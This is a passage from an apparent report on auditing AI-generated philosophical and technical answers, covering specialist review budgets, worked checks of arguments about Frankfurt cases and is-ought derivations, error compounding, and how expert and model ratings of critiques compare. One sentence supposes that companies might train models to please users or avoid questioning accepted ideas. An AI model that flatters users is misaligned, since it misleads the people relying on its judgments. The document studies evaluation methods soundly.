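Most reviewers would keep looking for errors themselves, so the real loss would be smaller. But if two specialists saw the model's list early, their findings would also overlap more, which would make the audit look more complete than it is.

Reviewers should therefore submit their own marks before they see the model's. To measure over-reliance directly, the auditor can add a few false marks to the model's list and count how many the reviewers accept.

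In the *FARS* study, reviewers disclosed using a language model on their own initiative for 210 of the 282 reviews, mostly for polishing and summarising. Even a summary can affect which parts of a paper a reviewer reads closely.

### Whether critiques help people find flaws

In 2022 Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI had people look for flaws in summaries of texts, a task that needed no specialist knowledge. With model-written critiques next to the summaries, people found about 50% more flaws than they found alone, according to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025).

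OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) tested a critic model on computer code. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. So people improved the results mainly by rejecting false alarms.

Both experiments used models that are now obsolete. Current models find many more errors, as the tests on clinical trial papers showed, so their critiques should help more. But a specialist has less to gain from them than a layperson, and may lose time on plausible but wrong objections. None of the recent studies described here compared specialists with and without critiques, so how much critiques help them is unknown.

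Such a comparison needs long answers whose flaws are already known. A reviewer with a critique might reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason, and a verdict of "wrong" would not show this. *FindTheFlaws* provides five sets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, an artificial language. Experts have validated the correct solutions and identified the errors in the flawed ones. Researchers can therefore check whether reviewers found the real flaw, and can use the correct solutions to detect false alarms.

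The flaws in these solutions are easier to confirm because they are serious enough to make the final conclusion wrong, but the sets therefore leave out arguments that reach an acceptable conclusion from a contested premise. The sets have also been public since March 2025, so newer models may have trained on them. An auditor in philosophy would have to build a similar collection from errors confirmed in earlier audits.

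### Forty hours of specialist time

In an illustrative case, an auditor has 40 specialist hours to check 16 long answers with about 30 claims each, or about 480 in total. The auditor sorts the claims and finds that 240 need a lookup, 100 need a calculation or a program run, 20 need a proof check and 120 need judgment. Non-specialists and programs do the lookups and calculations, and a model writes the 20 proofs in Lean, without using any of the specialist hours.

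| Task for specialists | Hours |
|---|---|
| Two specialists separately mark the 16 answers, at 45 minutes per answer | 24 |
| Both mark four further answers with planted errors, mixed in with the rest | 6 |
| Both then go through a model's marks on all 20 answers, at six minutes per answer | 4 |
| One specialist who can read Lean compares the 20 formal statements with the original claims | 2 |
| One specialist rechecks 40 of the 360 claims that others have cleared | 2 |
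| A third specialist settles 12 disputes, at ten minutes each | 2 |
| **Total** | **40** |

If the specialists also did the lookups and calculations, they might need an hour per answer, and the 24 hours would cover 12 answers rather than 16.

The sample of 40 cleared claims is small, so even if all 40 are correct, the other 320 could still contain about 25 errors. If several of the 40 are wrong, especially if someone treated contested premises as facts, the auditor should sort the claims again before relying on the results. The four planted errors can expose a reviewer who isn't reading carefully, but they are too few to measure a detection rate.

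This plan produces a good list of errors but only a rough error rate. If four of the 16 answers contain a serious error, the rate is 25%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 50%. Having one specialist read each answer would cover 32 answers in the same 24 hours. If eight of those had a serious error, the interval would narrow to between 13% and 42%. But the auditor would then have no second opinion on any answer and couldn't estimate how many errors the specialists missed. For a first audit in a new field, two readers per answer are worth the loss of precision, because the auditor doesn't yet know how much the specialists will disagree.

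The best way to divide the work also depends on the subject. An engineering answer may contain dozens of figures that a program can check. In a philosophical argument, nearly everything except the quotations and citations may need judgment, so sorting saves less time and the same 40 hours cover fewer answers.

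## Checking a multi-step philosophical argument

Sorting the claims in a philosophical answer still leaves most of them for a specialist to check. The table gives a seven-step procedure for working through them, and some of the steps do not require a philosopher.

| Step | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the conclusion and the context | A careful lay reader, unless the question is itself technical |
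| 2. Number the premises and inferences | A lay reader or a model for what is on the page, a specialist for unstated assumptions |
| 3. Test each inference for validity | A logician, or a proof checker once someone has put the argument into symbols |
| 4. Check that key terms keep one sense | A lay reader for everyday words, a specialist for terms with a history |
| 5. Compare attributed views with the texts | Anyone who can follow the text, a specialist if its meaning is in dispute |
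| 6. Ask which premises the literature contests | A specialist |
| 7. Check that the conclusion claims no more than the argument has shown | A logician or a careful lay reader, after the other steps |

The reviewer should read the text fairly literally to identify its conclusion. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in its instructions to expert raters. A writer argues only that the single transferable vote, a system in which voters rank the candidates, resists tactical voting better than first-past-the-post. The objection that this system elects more extreme candidates is irrelevant, because the writer never claims that it is the better system overall.

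The context includes anything the person asking has already granted. If the question begins "assuming that people only have duties they can fulfil", relying on that principle is not an error in the answer, even if many philosophers reject it.

Numbering the inferences separately from the premises lets a reviewer object to a step while accepting its premises. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, describes a prototype called Pensatura that stores arguments in this form. Each record contains the premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, which can have its own objections. The system also stores rival readings of a source and separates an author's original argument from later improvements. A reviewer can keep the same kind of record in a spreadsheet.

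A reviewer who starts with the disputed premises, where a specialist has the most to say, may spend an hour on one that the conclusion doesn't need.

### Frankfurt's cases and determinism

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether people can be morally responsible for what they do if determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. It gives this invented answer:

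> Harry Frankfurt's cases show that responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise. Determinism threatens responsibility only by removing that ability. So determinism does not threaten responsibility, as Frankfurt concluded.

Many philosophers had accepted that people are responsible for an action only if they could have done something else. In 1969 Frankfurt published counterexamples. In a common later version, a neurosurgeon called Black has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. If Jones shows any sign that he is about to vote for the candidate Black dislikes, the device will make him vote for the other one. Jones decides for his own reasons to vote the way Black wants, so the device does nothing. He seems responsible for his vote, although he couldn't have voted differently.

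**Steps 1 and 2.** The conclusion is that determinism is no threat to responsibility, and the question grants nothing that would help to establish it. The argument has two premises and one inference:

1. Responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise.
2. Determinism threatens responsibility only by removing that ability.
3. So determinism does not threaten responsibility.

**Step 3** is valid if its premises can't be true while its conclusion is false. Determinism could threaten responsibility only by removing the ability to do otherwise, but removing something that responsibility doesn't require is no threat to it. The inference is therefore valid, and a first-year logic student or a proof checker could confirm it.

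**Step 4.** Some philosophers take "able to do otherwise" to mean that the person would have acted differently if they had wanted to. People can have that ability even if determinism is true, so premise 2 needs a stricter sense, in which someone could have acted differently with the past and the laws of nature exactly as they were. If premise 1 were true only in the looser sense, the argument would switch meanings and the inference would fail, although each sentence might look fine on its own. The reviewer writes the strict sense into both premises and continues. A logician who didn't know that the phrase has two established meanings would have had no reason to check for this switch.

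**Step 5.** Frankfurt argued that the old principle was false and proposed replacing it with the principle that people are not responsible for an action if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise. He added that this new principle did not seem to conflict with the view that responsibility is compatible with determinism. The answer makes a stronger claim. Anyone who opens the paper can see the difference, but a specialist working from memory might miss it, because Frankfurt did believe that responsibility and determinism are compatible.

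**Step 6.** Philosophers dispute both premises. The main objection to premise 1 is the "dilemma defence", which Robert Kane and David Widerker developed. It concerns the sign the device uses to predict Jones's choice. If the sign guarantees his choice, determinism already holds in that part of the story, and someone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee his choice, Jones was still able to choose differently after it appeared. Either way, the example hasn't shown someone who is responsible without that ability. Frankfurt's defenders have since designed cases to avoid the dilemma, but philosophers disagree about whether they succeed.

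Source incompatibilists reject premise 2. They think determinism rules out responsibility because it puts the ultimate source of our actions outside us, in events before we were born. Some of them accept Frankfurt's counterexamples, so defending premise 1 doesn't answer them. They can also point out that the device takes away Jones's alternatives but has no part in what he does, whereas under determinism the causes that leave him no alternative also cause his vote. Many philosophers think actions with such causes can still be our own, but they have to argue for that.

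The words "no threat" in step 7 are too strong. At most, Frankfurt's cases show that determinism doesn't undermine responsibility *merely* by removing the ability to do otherwise. A defensible answer would say this, add that some philosophers doubt even that much, and explain why others think determinism threatens responsibility for other reasons.

The reviewer can now record three errors:

| Passage | Error | Severity |
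|---|---|---|
| "only by removing that ability" | Presents a contested premise as settled | Major |
| "show" | Presents a contested premise as settled | Major |
| "as Frankfurt concluded" | Overstates the source | Minor |

The overstated conclusion follows from the premises, so it belongs in the record as a consequence and not as a fourth error.

The error in premise 1 is easier for a lay reader to find than the error in premise 2. Long encyclopedia articles on Frankfurt's cases discuss the dilemma defence, so a lay reader who looks up the cases has a good chance of learning that premise 1 is disputed. The problem with premise 2 is the word "only", and nothing in the sentence suggests what to search for. Someone who already knows the term "source incompatibilism" can find plenty to read about it, but a lay reader probably wouldn't think to search for it.

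The reviewer can mark these errors even while accepting both premises, but refuting the argument requires more than marking them.

### From "is" to "ought"

The difference matters for a second example, in which experts rated attempts to refute an argument. In the dataset that Cooper and colleagues built, each entry pairs a position, a text that argues for something, with a critique, a text that objects to it. One position is meant to show that a moral conclusion can follow from purely factual premises, which many philosophers since David Hume have thought impossible. In slightly different words, it runs:

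1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to the position, both premises are factual because one reports a belief and the other is about whether some beliefs are true. Two of the critiques agree that the conclusion follows from the premises but that the argument still fails to get from "is" to "ought", and they differ only in their reasons.

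One critique is that premise 1 "already contains an 'ought'", but the word appears only as part of what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks the marriage would be a disaster can accept premise 1, and so can someone who thinks nothing is right or wrong, because both can check it by asking her. In the same way, a marine biologist can agree that "Tom believes that whales are fish", because it is a claim about Tom.

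According to the other critique, the "ought" is in premise 2. For the argument to work, "everything Aunt Dahlia believes" has to include her beliefs about what people ought to do. Premise 2 then implies that whenever she believes someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. That is a moral claim, and no one can accept it while staying neutral about Bertie's duties.

*Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap* (Maitzen 1998) explains a test by the philosopher Toomas Karmo that makes the difference between the premises more precise. Karmo calls a sentence ethical if, with all the facts held fixed, it would be true on one moral standard and false on another. Suppose that Bertie ought to marry Madeline on standard K but not on standard M, and that Aunt Dahlia's other beliefs are all factual and true. Premise 1 is then true on both standards, since she holds the belief about Bertie either way. Premise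 2 is true on K and false on M, so it is the ethical one by Karmo's test.

Karmo's test also gives a general argument against deriving "ought" from "is". If a valid argument has true premises, its conclusion is true. If that conclusion is ethical, some other moral standard would make it false. But a valid argument can't have true premises and a false conclusion, so at least one premise must also be false on that standard, which makes that premise ethical.

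### Rating the two critiques

Cooper and colleagues rate critiques from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. For the critique of premise 1, the table gives the range of scores from three experts, all authors of the dataset, and the scores from Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025.

| Dimension | What it measures | Critique of premise 1: experts | Critique of premise 1: Opus 4 | Critique of premise 2: experts |
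|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0 to 0.10 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0 to 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Clarity | How well a reader can pin down its meaning | 1 | 1 | 0.90 to 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to its argument | 0 | 0 | 0 |
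| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one objection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0 to 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 to 1 |

The model rated the critique of premise 1 as clear, concise and aimed at the right target, exactly as the experts did. Its only error was on whether the objection succeeded, which requires philosophical judgment. A fluent but bad critique will usually score well on the other dimensions, so an auditor who averaged all seven scores would miss the error.

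Opus 4 drew the relevant distinction in its written reasoning, where it described premise 1 as "grammatically descriptive" because it reports what someone believes. But the model then concluded that the content of the belief "smuggles in" a moral claim, and praised the critique for spotting the well-known fallacy of hiding a moral assumption among factual premises. The critique looks like it exposes that fallacy, and the model seems to have matched it to the pattern without checking whether the pattern applied.

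Cooper and colleagues chose this example because it was one of the model's largest mistakes, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. They describe this kind of mistake as fairly typical, since the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. Giving models a few worked examples beforehand made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures. Opus 4 is long obsolete, and newer models may well get this case right.

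The example is still useful for designing an audit. Both critiques conclude that Aunt Dahlia's argument fails, so the audit record has to include which premise a checker rejected and why.

A critique's centrality is the share of a position that would be lost if the critique were right about its target. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each independently have a 50% chance of being true, and that either would establish Z. The chance of Z is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. If a critic refutes X, the chance of Z falls by a third, to 50%, so the centrality of an attack on X is about 1/3.

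Strength is how far the critique refutes its target, and centrality multiplied by strength measures how much the critique damages the position. A complete refutation of X has a centrality of 1/3 and a strength of 1, so the product is 1/3. If the critic also attacks Y without success, the target becomes the whole argument. Centrality rises to 1 and strength falls to 1/3, so the product stays the same. Critics therefore don't lose points here for adding an objection that fails, although any false claims in it lower the correctness score.

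The correctness score gives more weight to claims that matter more to the critique. The critique of premise 1 correctly says that the conclusion follows from the premises, but two experts gave it 0 for correctness and the third gave it 0.2, because the claim its objection depends on is false. Clarity means that the meaning is precise, even if it takes effort to work out, so a dense but rigorous proof can score 1. Dead weight includes remarks such as "the position ignores the nuanced complexities of the issue", unless the critic names the complexities, but it doesn't include bad arguments.

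The overall score starts from the product of centrality and strength, and the rater adjusts it for insight, clarity, mistakes and padding. A complete refutation in a rambling text full of errors might get only 0.5.

Under these rules, appeals to authority add nothing to a critique's strength. "Most philosophers reject dualism" scores 0 against an argument for dualism because it gives no reason to think dualism is false. A reviewer of the Frankfurt answer who writes only "source incompatibilists reject this" has correctly marked an audit error, but the comment would score 0 for strength as a critique. To score higher, the reviewer would have to explain why the source of an action matters. An auditor who records both errors and critique strength should keep them in separate columns.

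### What specialists still dispute about the example

The Aunt Dahlia argument comes from a long-running debate. In 1988, Karmo discussed an earlier version in which everything Alfie says is true and Alfie says that everyone ought to be sincere. According to Nelson (2007), in *More Bad News for the Logical Autonomy of Ethics*, Karmo credited that version to Danny Mond, and Nelson independently developed a similar argument in a 1995 paper. The version with Aunt Dahlia, Bertie and Madeline, characters in P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels, probably comes from that paper.

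A reviewer who knows only the slogan "you can't derive an ought from an is" could miss several errors in an answer about it. Arthur Prior published counterexamples to the simplest form of the slogan in 1960, and Pigden discusses one in *Snare's Puzzle/Hume's Purpose*. Its premise is that the English drink a lot of tea, and its conclusion is that either they drink a lot of tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The inference is valid, and the conclusion contains an "ought" that the premise lacks.

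Pigden's solution is to restrict the rule. The "ought" in Prior's conclusion doesn't affect the inference's validity, because the inference would be just as valid if it ended "or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs". Pigden calls such an "ought" vacuous and defends the claim that no *non-vacuous* "ought" follows from an "is". Brown's *Two Versions of Hume's Law* instead distinguishes a strong version of the rule, which Prior refuted, from a weaker one that survives. An answer that presents the unrestricted rule as a proven law of logic therefore contains an error that only a specialist would see.

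Karmo's test has critics too. Maitzen gives the example "Capital punishment is morally wrong, and Montreal is south of New York." Montreal is north of New York, so the sentence is false on every moral standard and the test classifies it as non-ethical, although anyone who asserts it takes a moral position. Maitzen also offers a derivation of his own:

1. Some moral claims are true.
2. Either no moral claim is true, or torturing babies for fun is wrong.
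3. So torturing babies for fun is wrong.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and Maitzen argues that neither premise is a moral claim. Premise 1 is about morality without saying that anything in particular is right or wrong. Premise 2 would be true even in a world with no moral truths, so it can't be a moral truth there. Philosophers who think no such derivation can succeed will look for the moral claim in premise 2, much as the successful critique did with Aunt Dahlia.

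It is also harder than it looks to tell whether Aunt Dahlia's conclusion follows. Brian Weatherson (2003), in *Ethical Naturalism reredux*, distinguishes arguments that are valid because of their logical form from those whose premises can't be true while the conclusion is false. His example, which he credits to Gideon Rosen, uses the invented verb "flurg", which means to do something one ought not to do in front of small children. From "Jack is with small children" it seems to follow that Jack ought not to flurg. A proof checker that treats "flurg" as an undefined symbol will reject the step. It may accept the step once someone enters the definition, but the definition contains an "ought".

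A similar choice arises with Aunt Dahlia. The original wording puts the sentence about Bertie in quotation marks. If someone enters it into a proof checker that way, the premises establish only that the sentence is true, and a further rule is needed to conclude that Bertie has the duty. Pigden (2026) argued in a July talk that the rule about "ought" holds under either treatment of truth. If calling a sentence true amounts to asserting it, Nelson's argument is valid, but its premises then use "ought" and don't just mention it. If we treat the meaning of the quoted sentence as unknown, the argument is invalid until someone adds a premise, and that premise uses "ought".

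On the first of these theories, the idea that the premises contained an "ought" from the start has some merit. The critique that Opus 4 praised still fails, because it pointed to premise 1 alone and offered no theory of truth. But a specialist in this debate might therefore hesitate to give either critique the highest or lowest possible score. The three experts are specialists in philosophical argument, and they were right about which critique is better. To judge whether the successful one deserves a perfect score for correctness, an auditor would want someone who had read Karmo, Maitzen, Nelson and Pigden.

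### How small risks add up

Doubts about premises add up even in the two examples, which have only two premises each. Suppose a philosopher is 80% confident that responsibility doesn't require the ability to do otherwise, and 70% confident that determinism doesn't threaten responsibility in any other way. If the two questions are unrelated, she should be 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% confident that both premises are true. The argument alone doesn't justify more confidence than that in its conclusion, though she may have more because the conclusion could be true for other reasons.

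Longer arguments need very reliable steps. If each of 15 steps has a 98% chance of being sound, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are sound is 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%. So about 26% of such arguments contain at least one bad step, and with 30 steps, about 45% do. To lower the 15-step figure to 5%, each step would have to be sound about 99.7% of the time.

A checker's errors also accumulate across steps. A human reviewer or model judge that wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps will raise at least one false alarm in about 26% of sound 15-step arguments. A false alarm rate that is acceptable for checking single claims can therefore be too high for judging a whole argument.

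The independence assumption is doubtful, however. A model that has misunderstood a debate will probably make several bad steps in the same argument, so the errors cluster in fewer arguments. The share of arguments containing a bad step could be anywhere from 2%, if every step in a flawed argument were bad, to 15 × 2% = 30%, if each flawed argument had only one bad step. Assuming independence gives a figure near the top of this range.

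Moderate clustering of errors makes less difference than one might expect. Suppose 10% of the arguments are on difficult subjects, where the model gets 11% of steps wrong, and it gets 1% wrong in the rest. The average is still 2% per step. About 83% of the arguments on difficult subjects and 14% of the others then contain a bad step, or 21% overall. An auditor can measure the clustering by recording which argument each bad step is in and comparing the share of faulty arguments with the share expected if errors were independent.

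The assumption that all steps are equally risky is also unrealistic. If an argument has 14 routine steps that are each 99.9% likely to be sound and one contested premise that is 75% likely to be true, the chance of at least one bad step is again 26%, but nearly all of the risk comes from the contested premise. A reviewer who divides their time equally among the 15 steps would spend only one fifteenth of it on that premise. Strong models probably produce arguments closer to this second pattern, since the systems in the First Proof project handled routine steps carefully and treated the hard ones thinly. If so, that is a reason to do step 6 of the procedure thoroughly, even if it leaves less time for the procedure's other steps.

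A bad step doesn't always ruin an argument, because the conclusion may have other support. If two lines of 15 steps lead to the same conclusion, and each has a 74% chance of being sound throughout, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.26², or about 93%. But that again assumes independence, and two lines of argument in the same answer often share a premise. If every line depends on a contested premise that has a 75% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is sound can't exceed 75%, no matter how many there are.

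## What expert ratings of philosophical arguments show

An auditor of philosophical answers has no answer key, because nobody can write down the correct answer to whether people have free will or which moral theory is right. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset of positions and critiques on the idea that experts can agree about how good an argument is even when they disagree about its conclusion. If that is true, expert ratings can partly replace an answer key, but otherwise an error rate for philosophical answers measures little more than the reviewers' opinions.

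Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Bob could object that some acts seem wrong even when they have the best consequences, such as killing one person to save five. Or he could object that the theory breaks down if the amounts of well-being are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that both are sensible objections if Alice hasn't addressed them, and that the first is more central. The objection about infinity is easier to make rigorous, since the first relies on intuitions, but it hardly matters if Alice was only talking about finite amounts.

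The example contains three claims: arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, they are easier to judge when it is clear what the other side has already said, and it sometimes helps to judge one aspect at a time. Cooper and colleagues have no theoretical proof of these claims. They point out that textbooks mostly teach arguments, and that few big debates in philosophy have ended, yet both sides often accept that certain arguments are important.

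### The 951 critiques

The dataset contains 951 rated critiques of 442 positions on subjects such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics, the philosophy of mind and politics. The largest group of positions comes from books, and others come from magazines, blogs, students' coursework and language models. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques.

Six people gave 1,458 ratings, but Emery Cooper gave 946 of them. Caspar Oesterheld gave 211, and the other four gave 301 in total, many on the same critiques. Well over half of the critiques therefore have a rating from only one person. A rating took about 5 to 15 minutes for short texts.

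A more expensive design has every rater label every item. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), three annotators with legal training each answered 14 questions about each of the 220 court opinions in the test set. This produced 9,240 labels, and a researcher can check any of them against two others. However, the questions are about the legal philosophy behind an opinion, not whether an argument succeeds.

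Some of the critiques were chosen to be hard for models. Cooper and colleagues generated many critiques, had their best model judges rate them, and picked from those the judges disagreed on most. They also added critiques that the judges had rated highly, whether rightly or wrongly. As with Humanity's Last Exam, a model's score on the dataset therefore doesn't show how often it would misjudge an ordinary critique.

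The dataset is also easier than it should be because a judge could do fairly well by recognising a critique's style and ignoring its argument. The model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote are almost always strong. The human raters couldn't see where a critique came from, but they could often tell when a model had written it.

### Scoring a judge

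To compare a model's ratings with an expert's, Cooper and colleagues calculate a loss, where 0 means identical ratings and 1 is the worst possible result. It uses the same seven dimensions as the Aunt Dahlia example:

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × correctness + 0.1 × clarity + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term is the absolute difference between the model's score and the expert's. The table applies the formula to Claude Opus 4's rating of the failed critique, which located the "ought" in Aunt Dahlia's belief about Bertie.

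| Score | Cooper | Opus 4 | Gap | Weight | Adds to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Centrality × strength | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Correctness | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | | **0.73** |

The other two experts who rated this critique have losses of 0.02 and 0.045 against Cooper. Their scores differ only slightly from hers, on correctness, strength and the overall rating.

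The formula multiplies centrality by strength because raters can divide the same fault between the two scores in different ways. Suppose a critic says that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is bad because it fails a certain test, but the test is unimportant. One rater may see a central objection that fails and another a successful objection to a minor point, but the product is low either way. If Cooper gave a critique less than 0.5 for clarity, the formula uses only the clarity and overall scores, because her other scores mean little if she couldn't tell what the critic was arguing.

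A loss of this kind also depends on how generously a judge scores. The average overall score in the dataset is a bit above 0.3, so a judge that rates most critiques as decent will do badly even if it ranks them correctly. When Cooper and colleagues measured squared errors in the overall score, only a few of the leading models did better than giving every critique the average score.

They therefore use a second measure, which uses only the order of the model's ratings. For each pair of critiques of the same position, there is no penalty if the model rates the expert's preferred critique higher. If it rates the other one higher, the penalty is the difference between the expert's two scores, and if it rates them equally, the penalty is half that difference. The penalty for reversing two critiques that the expert scored at 0.45 and 0.43 is only 0.02, while the penalty for reversing the two critiques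 of the Aunt Dahlia argument, which Cooper scored at 0 and 1, is 1.

### How close the models came

On the ranking measure, where lower is better, random guessing scored 0.173, and GPT-5, the best model in the test, scored 0.080. Random guessing incurs half the maximum possible loss, so GPT-5 did about as well as a judge that gets a little under a quarter of the comparisons wrong, with wide gaps counting for more than narrow ones. Newer models usually did better than older ones from the same company, and larger models better than smaller ones. Cooper and colleagues hadn't assumed this would happen, since companies might have trained newer models to please users or to avoid questioning accepted ideas, and both habits would make them worse at philosophy.

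The table uses the weighted loss to show how far three experts and GPT-5 were from Cooper's first ratings of the same critiques.

| Expert | Critiques also rated by Cooper | Expert's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

GPT-5's ratings were 28% to 50% further from Cooper's than the other experts' were, although its margin of error overlaps with Kastner's. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the top models are beginning to approach expert performance. That seems fair for the average critique, but an average loss of 0.2 can include a few losses as high as 0.73, and an auditor wants to catch those cases.

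Extra reasoning made little difference to how well models ranked critiques. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models. The two models in each pair were the same or nearly the same, except that one had been trained to reason at length before answering or had that option switched on. The reasoning version did better in six pairs and worse in three, and one pair tied. The largest difference was 0.015, and each score has a margin of error of about 0.02.

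Thinking may still help models judge arguments. The prompt told every model to think step by step, so even the models without extra reasoning wrote out some of their thoughts first. The two top-ranked models, GPT-5 and o3-pro, both reason at length, and neither had a counterpart without extra reasoning to compare it with. Cooper and colleagues suspect the cause is that training relies on mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers, and that the skills don't carry over to philosophy.

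Korkmaz and del Rio Chanona (2025) provide some support for that explanation in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic*. They gave models seven tasks based on research papers, peer reviews and grant proposals, such as identifying claims and writing rebuttals. Models that reason well in general struggled, but small models trained on the steps of scientific argument came close to or beat much larger commercial systems. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), a study of 54 models, also found no systematic advantage for the latest reasoning models. But it measured how closely a model's pattern of answers on a public issue matches that of people who have deliberated about it, and a model can differ from them without reasoning badly.

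### What has changed since GPT-5

The newest model in Cooper and colleagues' results is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and has since replaced several times. Across the whole dataset, GPT-5 had a loss of 0.211, compared with 0.236 for OpenAI's o3, released four months earlier. Three more drops of that size would have brought its successors level with the human experts. Current models may well have reached that level, but two data points are a weak basis for a forecast.

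*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) covers newer models, but it tests whether a model's own arguments withstand scrutiny. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same average score, 0.79, so an auditor who compared only averages would have thought them equally good, but DeepSeek's overall failure rate was 4.3% and Sonnet's was 54.8%. Almost no argument from any model failed for being irrelevant, so relevance no longer distinguishes good models from bad ones. Opus 4's rating of the failed Aunt Dahlia critique fits this pattern.

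### What happened when the experts talked

Cooper and colleagues also tested their own ratings. Four people rated a random set of 52 critiques of 19 positions without seeing one another's scores, and two more rated some of them. The raters then discussed their disagreements for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. They were told to change a rating only because of an argument, never because the others disagreed.

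The raters' average losses against the final average rating ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's loss was 0.169.

The final figures slightly understate how far each rater is from the others, because each person's own scores are part of the average. With four raters, someone who is 0.069 from the average is about 0.092 from the average of the other three, which is still much closer than GPT-5. It is fairer to compare GPT-5 with the raters' first scores, since GPT-5 wasn't given anyone's arguments, and the gap between GPT-5 and the raters is smaller on those scores.

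Part of GPT-5's apparent error was noise in the human scores. Its loss on these critiques was 0.206 when measured against Cooper's first ratings alone, and almost a fifth lower when measured against the group's final average. An auditor who grades a model against one reviewer's first impressions will make the model look worse than it is.

Cooper had also reread most of her ratings before the discussion and before she saw anyone else's. This reduced her loss from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult the best model judges while rereading, but her impression was that most of the benefit came from looking again. No one measured the two effects separately, and the models have improved a great deal since. Even so, asking reviewers to reread their own ratings before adjudication takes little effort and appears to remove many errors that would otherwise take up meeting time.

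Most of the large disagreements arose because the raters had understood the position or the critique differently, had different ideas of how much detail a critic must give to refute something, or disagreed about whether a line of argument was right. Large gaps in the correctness ratings often arose simply because a rater had estimated the share of true claims by eye and got it wrong.

Discussion brought nearly all of the large disagreements down to a gap of at most 0.3 between any two raters. Three remained large:

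- In one case, the raters had different interpretations of the text and went on finding each other's implausible.
- In another, the position was that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critic compared someone born without legs with someone whose government removes their legs at birth, and argued that it would be odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Overall ratings ran from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling the rater found the comparison.
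- The third position called for ethnic quotas in every residential district, with forced relocation if necessary. The critic replied that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Ratings ran from 0.13 to 0.70, because the raters disagreed about whether anyone who proposes forced relocation must already have taken that into account.

The second case is a real philosophical dispute, and more information about the text wouldn't settle it. The third might go away if the position included a sentence about the right to choose where to live.

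### Whether the agreement supports the thesis

The obvious weakness is the choice of raters. Four of the six are among the dataset's authors, and the other two are people they thank for helpful discussions. Several of the subjects, such as AI safety and decision theory, have small groups of people who read the same essays and can easily come to think alike. One of the position texts is a blog post by Oesterheld. The raters may agree on which arguments are good because they share the assumptions that make those arguments look good. If so, their agreement would reflect the same kind of shared blind spot that makes capture-recapture estimates too low.

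Cooper and colleagues reply that differences of interpretation caused far more disagreement among raters than disputes about conclusions did. In one case in the test, raters with opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was true largely agreed on how strong the critique was. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results, and say that rating arguments substantially reduces subjectivity but doesn't eliminate it.

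The case with opposite views is the best evidence for the thesis, but it is only one case. A proper test would deliberately recruit raters who disagree, for example five philosophers who think the mind is physical and five who don't, and have them all rate critiques of both views. If ratings differ no more between the two camps than within each camp, shared views can't explain the agreement. The experiment would be fairly quick, since a short critique takes minutes to rate.

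The ratings also don't show that arguments are *easier* to judge than conclusions, as the thesis claims, because the raters didn't record how likely they thought each conclusion was. We know how closely they agreed on the critiques, but they may agree just as closely on many of the conclusions.

Cooper and colleagues take the disputes about interpretation as support for their claim that arguments are easier to judge in context, because many of them arose where a text left out its background. They may well be right, but if agreement supports their thesis and disagreement supports the part about context, it is hard to see what would count against it. They could test the claim by adding the missing background to the disputed texts and giving them to new raters. Systems that store an argument with its sources and rival readings, such as the Pensatura prototype that Clay describes, could supply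 that background, though Pensatura is so far limited to philosophical questions about AI research.

Another example in the dataset is closer to the problem of specialist errors. The position is that choosing an embryo because the child will be deaf is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critic relies on a "person-affecting" view, on which an act is bad only if it is worse for some particular person. The deaf child would not have existed if the parents had chosen another embryo, so the choice isn't worse for that child, whereas deafening a newborn is clearly worse for the newborn.

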